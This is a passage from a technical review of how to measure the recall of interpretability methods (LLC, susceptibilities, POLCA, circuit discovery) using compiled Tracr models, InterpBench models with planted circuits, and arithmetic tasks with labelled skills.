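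But these methods assume that training has left the weights near a minimum of the loss. Baker and colleagues centre the localized posterior on a local minimiser, and compiled weights may not be one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *INTERPBENCH* (2024) that, for programs that output labels, Tracr only sets the weights to produce the expected label and doesn't minimise the cross-entropy loss.

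Suppose a model chooses among four labels and gives the correct one a score of 1 and the others 0. The correct label then has a probability of 0.475, for a loss of 0.74. Doubling the weights that produce the scores raises the probability to 0.71 and lowers the loss to 0.34, without changing any answers. The sampler can therefore move from the compiled weights to weights with lower loss. Since the LLC estimate subtracts the loss at the starting point from the average loss over the draws, it could be negative.

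An experimenter can avoid this by scoring the altered copies against the compiled model's own output probabilities instead of the correct labels. No copy can then do better than the original, so the compiled weights are a minimum of the loss. Programs that output numbers, such as frac_prevs, cause less trouble because their usual loss is squared error, and a compiled model that computes the right numbers already has a loss close to zero.

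A further difficulty is that Tracr by default multiplies attention scores by 100, so that a head attends almost exclusively to the tokens it selects. The head in frac_prevs has to spread its attention evenly over all tokens so far. If a disturbance raises one token's unscaled score by 0.01, the scaled score rises by 1, and that token gets about 2.7 times the weight of each of the others. The same disturbance has almost no effect on a head that selects a single token, because that token's score is already far above the rest. A sampler setting that suits one of these heads could easily miss the other, even though the two may be equally important to their programs. The miss would be due to how Tracr builds heads, and would have nothing to do with how trained networks behave.

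An unused layer in a compiled model can also have a nonzero susceptibility, even though it contains no mechanism. Most of the model's weights are zero, and SGLD adds noise to all of them, so a layer that did nothing starts writing noise into the residual stream, which can raise the loss. The unused layers are therefore a useful baseline, and a method should get credit for locating a mechanism only if the component's response differs clearly from that of the unused layers.

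### Training a model to carry the circuit

Even if the sampling works, compiled weights are very unlike trained ones. Gupta and colleagues object that most weights and activations in compiled models are zero, and that features never share dimensions, although they are thought to do so in real networks. Lindner and colleagues themselves describe tests on compiled models as a minimum bar for a method, not a full validation.

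One remedy is to train a network on the program's inputs and outputs, but the network may solve the task some other way. An experiment by Lindner and colleagues shows how easily this happens. They froze all the weights of a compiled sorting model and trained only one matrix, which squeezed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The training objective also rewarded matching the original output of every layer. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed around 0.8 (1 would be a perfect match), so the compiler's record no longer described the model exactly. The compressed model seemed to encode each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled model used a separate dimension for each possible position.

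Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained with its circuit as part of the objective. Nearly all are based on Tracr programs. The transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, more than the compiled versions usually need, so some heads lie outside the circuit. Before training, the experimenter assigns each head or MLP of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new model.

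The training method, *strict interchange intervention training* (SIIT), relies on swapping activations. An *interchange intervention* runs a model on a base input b, but replaces the output of one component with what that component produces on a source input s. The loss has three terms:

interchange = Loss( compiled model on b with V swapped, new model on b with V′ swapped )

strictness = Loss( correct output for b, new model on b with U swapped )

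behaviour = Loss( correct output for b, new model on b )

V is a component of the compiled model, V′ is its counterpart in the new model, and U is a component of the new model that has no counterpart in the compiled model. Loss is cross-entropy if the program outputs labels and squared error if it outputs numbers.

An example is frac_prevs with "a c x" as the base and "x a x" as the source. On the base, is_x is 0, 0, 1 and the correct output is 0, 0, 1/3. Swapping in is_x from the source, which is 1, 0, 1, changes the compiled model's output to 1, 1/2, 2/3. The interchange term penalises the new model unless swapping its own first MLP has the same effect. The strictness term penalises it if swapping an unassigned head moves the output away from 0, 0, 1/3. The behaviour term covers runs without a swap.

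The strictness term is new. An earlier method, interchange intervention training, never intervened on the unassigned components, so a network trained that way could get every answer right and respond correctly to every swap in the circuit while other components also influenced the output. Gupta and colleagues got this result when they set the weight of the strictness term to zero.

They trained the 16 models used in their main evaluation until both kinds of swap gave the right output every time on validation data, which usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU. For 69 later models, they added the three terms into one loss and made the strictness term harder to satisfy by swapping each unassigned component with a probability of 50%, which tests many of them together. The earlier version swapped only one unassigned component at a time, so the components that weren't swapped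 could become active as backups.

### How well the planted circuit holds

To check the circuits, Gupta and colleagues swapped each component in turn and measured how often the output changed. In 11 of the 16 main models, swapping any component of the circuit changed the output every time. For components outside the circuit, the median effect was zero in every model, and the largest effect in any model was 9%. Replacing a component's output with its average over the dataset also clearly separated the circuit's components from the rest.

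Oddly, in one model that simply copies its input, at least one component of the recorded circuit had no effect under either test. Failing to report such a component would lower a method's recall even though the component makes no difference, so an experimenter should remove it from the record or report it separately.

Setting component outputs to zero gave less clear results than swapping them. In a model that compares the fractions of opening and closing brackets, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the model's outputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, although researchers widely consider this kind of ablation unreliable. One reason for the discrepancy is that the rest of the network can rely on a component that writes the same vector on every input. Swapping in that component's output from another input changes nothing,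 but zeroing it removes a vector the network needs.

Gupta and colleagues also replaced all components outside the circuit with their averages at once. The models that output labels kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. The frac_prevs model's accuracy fell to zero when an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the original. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a number between 0 and 1, only 84% of its answers passed. Gupta and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the severity of the test, since changing many components at once can push the activations outside their normal range.

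These results matter more for developmental methods than for most others because SGLD perturbs the weights, usually all of them together, rather than swapping activations between ordinary inputs. It therefore also disturbs components that the network needs but whose output is constant. A method that reports one of these components has found a part that does affect the loss, but the finding will count as false when checked against the record.

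Gupta and colleagues tested how closely SIIT and compiled models resemble ordinarily trained ones. For frac_prevs, they compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix with that of a network trained only on the task. The divergence was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also removed components that a circuit discovery method had rejected, at various thresholds, and recorded the accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation with the results for ordinarily trained models was 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for compiled models. This answers the objection about strange weights fairly well, but neither test measures the shape of the loss around the solution, as the LLC and susceptibilities do.

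The gradients in the SIIT models were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to perfect scores. If the gradients of the loss with respect to the weights are also small, the pull back towards the starting point could dominate the sampling, which is the failure Lau and colleagues warn about.

### Circuit discovery on known circuits

InterpBench's first use was to compare methods that look for circuits by ablation or gradients. These methods score a network's *edges*, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Gupta and colleagues summarised the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen edge outside it. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

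They tested five methods on the 16 main models. ACDC, which removes edges one by one and measures the effect, did significantly better than two methods that learn which parts to keep. It clearly beat edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of each edge from a gradient. A version of EAP that averages gradients along a path between two inputs did about as well as ACDC. Earlier comparisons, on a few circuits found by hand, had shown less clear differences between ACDC and the other methods. In most cases, ACDC did at least as well on the compiled models as on the SIIT models, so compiled weights probably make circuits easier to find.

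*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built mainly around ordinary language models, but it includes one model with a known circuit. The model's task is to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. The planted circuit finds the name that occurs twice, passes this information on, and raises the scores of the other names. Training the model took 70 hours on one GPU.

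Mueller and colleagues note that precision and recall can be computed when the circuit is known, but they report AUROC. The best method, a variant of EAP with averaged gradients, reached 0.81. Another variant scored 0.71 on the planted model, though it did best overall on the ordinary models, where they could only measure how well a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour. Measuring the effect of each edge directly gave 0.28, worse than the 0.44 of random scores. They suggest that this method did poorly because it used fewer examples and tested each edge in isolation. The ranking is weak evidence because it comes from only one planted model, but it suggests that a good score for reproducing behaviour doesn't guarantee finding the right edges.

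The first useful recall figures came from *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026), which trained a neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit, using InterpBench models and a few new ones as examples. On 16 models held back for testing, the network had a median AUROC of 0.946. When it could select no more edges than the true circuit contains, its median recall was only 46%, with a precision of 53%. ACDC and EAP had higher recall and precision, despite slightly lower AUROCs.

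Such a gap is possible because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of a model's edges. For example, in a model with 1,000 edges, 57 of them in the circuit, a method might rank 50 wrong edges first and all 57 correct ones next. Each correct edge would rank above 893 of the 943 wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.947. But the top 57 edges would include only 7 correct ones, for a recall of 12%. Even the 46% measures recall of edges within a circuit, not the share of mechanisms the method would find.

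That requires a record of what each component does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) traced every circuit component in 84 InterpBench models back to the program variable it carries, to test whether AI agents could explain the components. Their best agent assigned the right type of role to 79% of them. The agents received the circuit in advance, so this figure doesn't measure recall either, but the annotations could serve as a list of planted mechanisms.

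The list has 163 components, an average of 1.94 per model. In a model with one component, recall can only be 0% or 100%, so an experimenter would have to pool the models. The pool contains 120 MLPs and only 43 attention heads, partly because so many of the programs do something simple to each number, such as cubing it. A method that found every MLP and no heads would have a recall of 74%. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the models because they had the same circuits as 8 others. Recall for each type of component, with duplicate circuits counted once, would be more informative than the pooled figure.

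None of these studies used developmental methods. No published study appears to have estimated LLCs or susceptibilities on a Tracr or InterpBench model, so the recall of these methods on such models is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from networks trained in the ordinary way. For example, Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on text ten times and got very similar LLC estimates each time, but these models had no planted circuit against which to measure recall.

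### Saved checkpoints as a training history

Unlike a compiled model, an InterpBench model has been through training. The public release includes the final weights, the settings and the list of circuit edges, but no intermediate checkpoints. Since the code is public and most runs are short, anyone could repeat the training and save them. This would open the models to all the methods:

| Method | Compiled model | InterpBench as released | InterpBench retrained with checkpoints |
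|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss curves | no | no | yes |
| LLC during training | no | no | yes |
| LLC of the final weights | yes, with a suitable loss | yes | yes |
| Susceptibilities of the final weights | yes, with a suitable loss | yes | yes |
| Susceptibilities during training | no | no | yes |

Such a run would also give each mechanism an independent date, which natural training lacks. At every checkpoint, the experimenter can swap the first MLP of the frac_prevs model and measure how often the output changes as it should. If this accuracy passes 90% at step 4,000, is_x formed at about that step, and she can compare this date with the one from the loss curves.

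SIIT forces the circuit to form, which may change when it appears. A planted mechanism might appear earlier than it naturally would, because the interchange term adds a training signal for it. It might also appear later, because the network isn't free to use whichever head happens to start doing the job. The loss curve may also show the wrong event. If the network first learns to compute the fraction in an unassigned head, and the extra terms then push the computation into the assigned one, the per-token loss drops when the network learns the task but could stay flat during the move, when the planted circuit forms.

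The extra terms also change how the final weights respond to disturbance, and the experimenter has to decide which loss to use for sampling. With the behaviour term alone, the sampler can drift towards solutions that use other components. If the trained weights minimise all three terms, sampling with all three can only shrink the set of nearby weights whose loss stays within a given tolerance, so the LLC stays the same or rises. The planted circuit could then be easier to detect than a natural circuit doing the same job. The strictness term could also make it easier to locate, since it suppresses the duplicates and backups that ordinary networks may have.

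A fairly small experiment could measure how much this matters. An experimenter could start three runs from the same initial weights, with the same data in the same order. The first would use only the behaviour term, and the second would use all three terms. The third would start with all three and drop the extra two once swaps confirm the circuit, to show whether the circuit survives ordinary training. If the loss on the same tokens falls at similar times and with a similar shape in all three runs, the planted history is a reasonable substitute for a natural one. If not, the checkpoints are still useful for finding failures, because a method that can't detect a mechanism that training has forced into a single component is unlikely to do better when the same mechanism is spread over several.

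### Checking a planted model before using it

The builder should first reload the saved model and test it on fresh inputs. Tan and colleagues did this with the models they trained when they tried to make 30 new ones with SIIT. Twenty-one failed to reproduce their program's behaviour and one program took too long to compile, which left only 8 usable models. They also found a defective model in the original InterpBench release.

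The builder should next test the components by intervention. Swapping each assigned component should change the output as the program predicts, and swapping the others, one at a time and together, should not change it. For developmental methods, the builder should also add random noise to the weights of one component at a time, at about the strength the sampler will use. This reveals components that pass the swap test but still affect the loss.

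The builder should also search for unplanned mechanisms on inputs unlike those used in training, because the strictness term keeps unassigned components from affecting the output only on the training kind. SIIT also works at the level of whole heads and doesn't control how a head does its job. Two heads could respond identically to swaps even if one works by choosing where to attend and the other by changing what it copies. Any extra mechanism found should be added to the record. Otherwise, a method that correctly finds it will be marked wrong and lose precision.

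Finally, the builder needs control models with the same behaviour and a different circuit. A simple control uses the same program but assigns its variables to different heads, and a method that locates mechanisms should report the new heads. A stronger control changes the algorithm. For example, a program can mark every token that isn't x, average those marks, and subtract the result from 1, instead of averaging is_x. The output is identical to that of frac_prevs, but the second MLP, previously unused, now does the subtraction. If a method reports the same mechanisms in both models, it is detecting the task and not the computation.

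## Recovering known arithmetic skills from loss curves

Unlike a compiled transformer, a small network trained on arithmetic has a training history. The experimenter can also label each token of an answer with the skills it requires, such as adding a carry. A *skill* here is something the task demands, and it may or may not correspond to a single mechanism in the network. Kangaslahti and colleagues used such labels to test their loss-curve method on addition, which is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the recall of such a method.

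### Why the average loss hides a skill

Suppose a network learns a skill that lowers the loss by 0.5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) on 1% of tokens. On those tokens, the probability of the right answer is multiplied by about 1.65. But the mean loss falls by only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 nats, which is hard to notice on a curve that is already falling.

Now suppose there are 100 such skills, each with its own 1% of tokens, and the network learns one every 100 steps. The network learns each skill suddenly, but the mean loss falls by only 0.005 nats each time, or 0.5 nats over 10,000 steps. The loss curve looks like a straight line on a plot.

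Real networks behave similarly. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small tasks, some much more frequent than others. The loss on each task dropped sharply at its own time, but the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median task's drop. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* found the same pattern in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The average of the S-shaped curves fitted to single tokens closely matched the model's overall loss curve. The drops had nearly the same shape whether they came early or late, so the overall curve depended mainly on how many tokens the model was learning at each point in training.

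### Five hundred planted skills

The idea that smooth curves conceal many small jumps became prominent in 2023, when Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), proposed that networks learn in indivisible units, which they called *quanta*. In their model, a network learns the most frequently used quanta first, and the k-th quantum helps on a share of samples proportional to k^−(α+1). If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the samples that use it, the loss still to be removed after n quanta is proportional to

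the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k > n ≈ n^−α / α

This is a smooth power law, even though the network acquires each quantum all at once.

To test the idea, they built a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, only one of which is on, followed by 100 random task bits. Every control bit has its own fixed set of three task bits, and the right answer is whether the number of ones among those three is odd. The network therefore has 500 skills to learn, one per subtask, and the active control bit identifies the one each input needs. Subtask frequencies fell off as a power law with exponent −1.4. As predicted, the loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, while the mean loss declined smoothly.

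The details fit the theory less well. The time to learn a subtask grew more slowly with its rarity than the theory predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) tried different optimiser settings on the same task and found none for which the loss fell exactly as the quanta model predicts.

This is an unusually good test model for recall because it has 500 planted skills and a label on every input. Michaud and colleagues tried a discovery method on it. They took 10,000 inputs on which a trained network had almost zero loss and clustered them by the gradient of the loss, since inputs that use the same part of the network should have similar gradients. Inputs from the same subtask did have more similar gradients on average. But when they ranked the clusters by size, the sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.1 instead of the true −1.4. The true exponent makes the tenth most common subtask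 25 times rarer than the most common one, whereas an exponent of −1.1 would make it 13 times rarer. The clustering must have split common subtasks, merged rare ones, or both.

They were interested in the exponent and didn't report how many of the 500 subtasks had their own cluster, which would have been a measure of recall. Recall would have been low anyway, because at these frequencies 10,000 random inputs include roughly 3,400 from the most common subtask and fewer than one from the rarest. Only about 40 subtasks would have 20 or more inputs, so if a cluster needs at least 20 members, even perfect clustering would have a recall of about 8%. Measuring recall on this task would require sampling the same number of inputs from every subtask.

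### Tokens that need several skills

In multitask sparse parity, every input needs exactly one skill. Michaud and colleagues call such inputs *monogenic*, after traits that depend on a single gene, and inputs that need several skills *polygenic*. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes rather than one, which suggests that most natural text is polygenic. They acknowledge that this could also happen because much of what networks learn isn't discrete.

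The shape of a polygenic token's loss curve depends on how its skills combine. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on tasks whose answer is 0 if two hidden bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. One bit is private to the task and the other is shared with other tasks. A network that can compute neither bit can only learn that the answer is usually 1, for a loss of 0.81 bits. Once it can compute the private bit, that bit determines the answer in half of the cases. In the other half, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. When the network learns the shared bit as well, the loss falls to zero, so the curve has one downward step for each skill.

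Skills are harder to recover from the loss curve when the task is parity. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) switched on four control bits at once, so that the answer was the combined parity of four sets of task bits. A network that can compute only three of the four parities still has no better than even odds of getting the answer right, so these partial skills don't lower the loss on the combined task. They do seem to help networks learn it. When the training data also included the four subtasks on their own, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task, compared with none of 40 when it didn't. The loss curve of the combined task would show a single drop, although the network probably relies on at least four earlier skills.

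Something similar can happen with carrying. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add binary numbers. While the loss was still on its plateau, a simple classifier could already predict some of the carry bits from the network's activations. When they erased the carry information from a network that had learned 16-bit addition, its loss rose from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. They also found that many of these early features faded again in networks trained with more compute, so a network's first version of a mechanism isn't always its final one. A loss curve shows when a mechanism starts to improve the answers, which may be well after it forms. This delay matters little for detecting the mechanism, but it could cause a large error in dating it.

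### From single weights to directions

Kangaslahti and colleagues developed their method for tokens that depend on several skills. It extends *loss change allocation* (LCA), which Lan, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019. LCA assigns each weight a share of every change in the loss by multiplying the slope of the loss with respect to that weight by the change in the weight. The shares add up to approximately the whole change. Because the slope changes during a step, Lan and colleagues also measured it partway through, and repeated this at finer intervals until the total error was below 1%.

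Attributing loss changes to single weights gave noisy results. In the networks that Lan and colleagues studied, only 50–58% of the weights that affected the loss at a typical step were lowering it. Kangaslahti and colleagues' method, *projection-oriented loss change allocation* (POLCA), therefore replaces single weights with directions that can involve all the weights. It also measures loss changes on one token at a time, whereas LCA measured them over the whole training set.

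POLCA first chooses the directions. At regular intervals during training, it takes the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. Each search excludes the directions it already has, so every new one is at right angles to the rest.

Next, it splits up each token's change in loss. For a token x, a direction b, and weights that move from w₀ to w₁ between two checkpoints, the first-order share is

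(slope of x's loss along b at w₀) × (distance moved along b) = (b · ∇ℓₓ(w₀)) × (b · (w₁ − w₀))

This treats the slope as constant. The second-order term corrects for curvature:

½ × (curvature of x's loss along b) × (b · (w₁ − w₀))²

If the slope is −2 and the weights move 0.3 along b, the first-order share is −0.6. If the curvature is 4, the slope has flattened to −0.8 by the end of the move, and the correction adds ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.18, for a total of −0.42. Kangaslahti and colleagues include the correction because they selected these directions for their high curvature. Computing the curvature for every token would take too much computation, so they scale the average curvature by how much the token's slope changed compared with the average slope.

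Adding up the shares over time gives each token one curve per direction, called its *projected loss*. POLCA removes the directions that bring no lasting decrease in the average loss. For each remaining direction, it also drops the tokens whose own projected loss rose. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups tokens with similar curves and marks the rest as outliers.

Most of the learning may happen outside these directions. *BSFA* (2025) describes experiments in which training stopped making progress when the weights could move only along the directions of highest curvature. Movement in the remaining directions produced most of the progress. Kangaslahti and colleagues know of this problem and expect that using later directions and removing those with no lasting benefit will reduce it. Still, they keep at most 50 directions for a network with over nine million weights, so their shares,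 unlike those in LCA, don't add up to the whole change in loss.

### Finding carries in three-digit sums

For the addition experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with about nine million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. They chose a new direction every 200 steps for 10,000 steps. They tracked the loss on 1,250 test sums, each with a four-digit answer (5,000 output tokens in total). They labelled each token with one of four skills according to its digit's place in the answer, and also with a carrying skill if it receives a carry from the column to its right.

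Clustering the ordinary per-token loss separated the digit skills fairly well, because the four places have very different loss curves. For carrying, the harder test, Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for the cluster with the highest share of carries, which is its purity for the carrying skill. They considered only clusters whose carries were mostly in the tens and hundreds places, because the thousands digit of the answer is always just a carry. They also measured the share of all carries that the cluster contained, which they call recall and this report calls coverage. The table gives both figures, along with the share of all clusters that had a "hidden breakthrough", a sharp change after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off.

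| Curves used for clustering | Purity of the best carry cluster | Its coverage, without outliers | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Change in per-token loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0 |
| LCA for the 50 largest weights | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, first-order only | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
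| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |

The purity in the first two rows is close to chance. If the digits are random, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry, so a cluster unrelated to carrying would be about 47% pure. The high coverage in these rows only means that the clusters were large. POLCA's best cluster, by contrast, consists almost entirely of carries.

It's less clear that POLCA needs its carefully chosen directions. Random directions reached a purity of 0.902, well above LCA, which used single weights, but they produced hardly any hidden breakthroughs. This suggests that a method can pick out the carries without detecting a late, sudden transition, and that the two columns measure rather different abilities.

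### Has POLCA found the carrying skill?

The carrying skill seems to pass the matching rule proposed earlier, which requires at least 80% purity and more than 50% coverage. But the coverage of 0.736 leaves out the outliers, and it may also leave out the tokens that POLCA discarded before clustering, an average of 2,360.8 out of 5,000 for each direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't specify whether those tokens count towards coverage. If they don't, and POLCA discarded carries at the same rate as other tokens, the cluster contains only 0.736 × 0.528, or 39%, of all the carries, and even less once the outliers are included. The carrying skill would then fail the test. The coverage of all carries is easy to compute from the original data by dividing the number of tens and hundreds carries in the cluster by the total in all 1,250 sums, which should be about 1,180.

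Luck is unlikely to explain the 97% figure, even though POLCA produces clusters for dozens of directions and the table reports only the best one. The minimum cluster size was 150, and a random set of 150 tens and hundreds digits would be 47% carries, give or take about 4 percentage points. Tuning is a more realistic source of bias, because Kangaslahti and colleagues chose both the clustering settings and the type of direction for their performance on this same addition task.

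To control for both problems, an experimenter could freeze all the settings, train a new network from a different random start, and test it on new sums. They would then shuffle the carry labels among tokens in the same digit place, record the highest purity of any cluster in any direction, and repeat this a thousand times. With clusters this large, the shuffled labels should rarely give a purity above about 65%. If the real labels still gave over 90% in the new network, with coverage over all the carries, the result would be convincing.

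The breakthrough column, like the match rate for Pythia-14M, is a share of the clusters that the method reported, so it can't replace recall. It also depends on a formula that picks the step where each curve bends most sharply. Even a curve that contains only noise has such a step, so a late bend isn't always a breakthrough.

### One label, several mechanisms

Even with a perfect carry cluster, we wouldn't know recall's denominator, the number of mechanisms in the network. The five labels describe the task, and Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't analyze the network's internals to find out how it carries. The carry label covers both using a carry and passing it on through a 9, which Quirke and Barez count as separate functions. POLCA couldn't have separated them in this experiment, because only about 120 of the 5,000 tokens involve a carry that passes through a 9, too few to meet the minimum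 cluster size.

There may also be no carrying mechanism to find. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that pretrained language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb about ranges of numbers and have no circuit dedicated to carries. A network that uses several such rules could still show a distinctive loss curve on every token that involves a carry.

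The digit skills aren't independent of one another either. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, and found that the networks learned the thousands digit first and the units last. The networks never learned the lower digits properly when the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training data with a random one, or when they kept the correct digit but excluded it from the loss. The order can differ between setups. In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, the loss for five-digit sums fell more slowly on the higher digits. So the times at which one network learned its skills can't serve as the ground truth for another.

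Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter English language model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that passed the filter, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Nobody knows how many such patterns the model had learned, so this result does not measure recall.

A better test would run POLCA on an adding network that someone has already analysed, such as the one-layer transformer of Quirke and Barez. The experimenter would retrain it with frequent checkpoints and confirm by ablation which of the five functions the new copy has. The test sums should contain several hundred tokens for each function, including the rare carries that pass through a 9. Recall would be measured over five functions at most, but ablation would have shown that the network uses each of them.

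## Recovering known circuits from susceptibilities and posterior sampling

Unlike POLCA, methods that sample from the localized posterior don't need a training history, so researchers can test them on any small model whose circuits are already known. Most of these tests use the three-million-parameter transformer from *Embryology of a Language Model*, which has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs.

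### Choosing inputs and components

The experimenter starts by choosing which tokens to evaluate and which components of the network to disturb. Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of their text collections and treated every attention head as a component.

A researcher can't tell from the output that no sampled token uses a mechanism, so she has to count beforehand how many tokens use each known mechanism. For induction, Baker and colleagues counted a token as continuing a pattern if it and the token before it had occurred as a pair earlier in the text, and if it follows that token at most 5% of the time in general. The 5% limit excludes pairs like "of the", which a model can predict without the earlier occurrence.

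The choice of component can also hide a mechanism. In Hitchcock and colleagues' transformer for grains of material, the susceptibility changed sign only when they disturbed the attention heads alone. When they disturbed all the weights, it stayed flat throughout training.

Their other model had a similar problem with its inputs. It generates 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. A cell is critical if, given the cells the model has already seen, no path can exist unless that cell is occupied. Most cells aren't critical, and these dominated the average, so the susceptibility measured over all cells mainly reflected how well the model matched the density of the grids. They had to restrict the loss to critical cells to see anything about paths.

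### Temperature, localization and step size

Baker and colleagues set the inverse temperature nβ to 30, the localization strength γ to 300 and the step size ε to 0.001. The ratio nβ/γ, here 0.1, corresponds to τr² in the formula of Ji and colleagues. At this ratio, a direction in the weights contributes half of its full amount if its curvature is 10, and less if it is flatter.

The step size sets a limit at the other end. Along a direction with curvature μ, each SGLD step multiplies the distance from the trained weights by

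1 − (ε/2) · (nβμ + γ)

before adding noise. If this factor is below −1, every step overshoots by more than the last and the sampler diverges. With these settings, that happens when μ exceeds about 123. If the loss were a parabola in every direction, the sampler would respond well only to constraints with curvatures between roughly 10 and 120.

If the experimenter raises nβ to 300 to detect flatter directions, the two limits become 1 and about 12. She then also has to reduce the step size, so the chain needs more steps to travel the same distance. Hitchcock and colleagues found that having to tune all three settings together left them little choice. They didn't systematically study how sensitive their results were to the settings, but they chose them using diagnostics that didn't involve the susceptibility. Using separate diagnostics is good practice, because otherwise an experimenter can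 keep adjusting the sampler until the known circuit appears.

Real losses can grow faster than parabolas. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N in its weights. With three layers, the loss can grow as the sixth power of the distance, and its slope as the fifth. If a draw strays too far, the slope pushes it back so hard that it may land somewhere even steeper. This failure is easy to detect because the loss rises sharply.

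Overly strong localization is harder to notice because the loss settles and everything looks normal. One check is to halve γ and see whether the findings change.

### Drawing the weight samples

The sampler usually runs several independent chains starting from the trained weights, and the experimenter discards the early steps of each. For their per-token results, Baker and colleagues ran four chains of 100 draws for every head, with all the other weights frozen.

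Successive draws resemble each other, so 400 draws contain less information than 400 independent ones. With 400 independent draws, two unrelated losses will typically show a correlation of about ±0.05 by chance. If the draws contain only as much information as 40 independent ones, the chance correlation rises to about ±0.16, which could easily hide a weak link between two inputs. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over chains only partly solves the problem. An experimenter can also repeat the analysis on each chain separately and distrust any finding that appears in only one.

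The average loss can also look settled while the loss on some inputs is still changing. The 2025 post *Interpreting Complexity* recommends plotting the losses of different groups of inputs separately, and reports that chains in which these losses had settled gave clearer clusters. Chains can also leave the trained solution, and the draws then describe a different network.

### From losses to a response matrix

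At each draw, the experimenter records the loss on every evaluation token and the average loss. The susceptibilities computed from these losses form a *response matrix*, with one row per token and one column per model component. Baker and colleagues rescaled each column to the same mean and spread, then extracted principal components separately for each layer. Each principal component pairs a pattern over tokens with a pattern over heads.

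Their estimator has a side effect that matters when reading the matrix. It uses two sets of chains, one in which only the head's weights move and one in which all weights move. Write Δ for a token's loss minus the average loss, and φ̄ for the average value of the head's observable. The estimate is

χ̂ = −(covariance of φ and Δ in the head's chain) + φ̄ · (average Δ in the full chain − average Δ in the head's chain)

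The average of Δ in the full chain is the same for every head, so it adds the same pattern to every column, up to a scale factor that the rescaling removes. Some of the agreement between heads may come from this term rather than from anything the heads have in common.

As in *Embryology of a Language Model*, the heads mostly respond alike. The first principal component explains 95.3% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.1% in layer 1. It is positive for word endings, closing brackets and induction patterns, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the model has learned to divide text into words. It may instead reflect how fragile each prediction is. A model tends to predict word endings and repeated sequences confidently, so their losses have more room to rise when all the weights move.

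The induction circuit appears in the second principal component, which explains 1.8% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.4% in layer 1. Researchers often keep only the few components that explain most of the variance, but doing so here would have missed the circuit.

Principal components also have to be orthogonal, so they can mix together two mechanisms that share heads. Clustering, for example by conductance, avoids this restriction but usually puts each token in only one group. Baker and colleagues don't expect principal components alone to be enough for larger models.

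Cost limits how small the components in the matrix can be, since each one needs its own chains. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 on one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 on one of Pythia-1.4B, each of which has 384 heads. Running chains for every neuron would cost far more, so in practice it is hard to locate a mechanism that occupies only a small part of a head.

### Calibration on models with a known coefficient

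Before looking for circuits, an experimenter can check the sampler on deep linear networks, whose LLC is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark can generate solutions with different known LLCs within the same linear network, so it can also test whether the sampler ranks them correctly. Baker and colleagues estimated their susceptibilities with plain SGLD instead of the adaptive version that did best on this benchmark.

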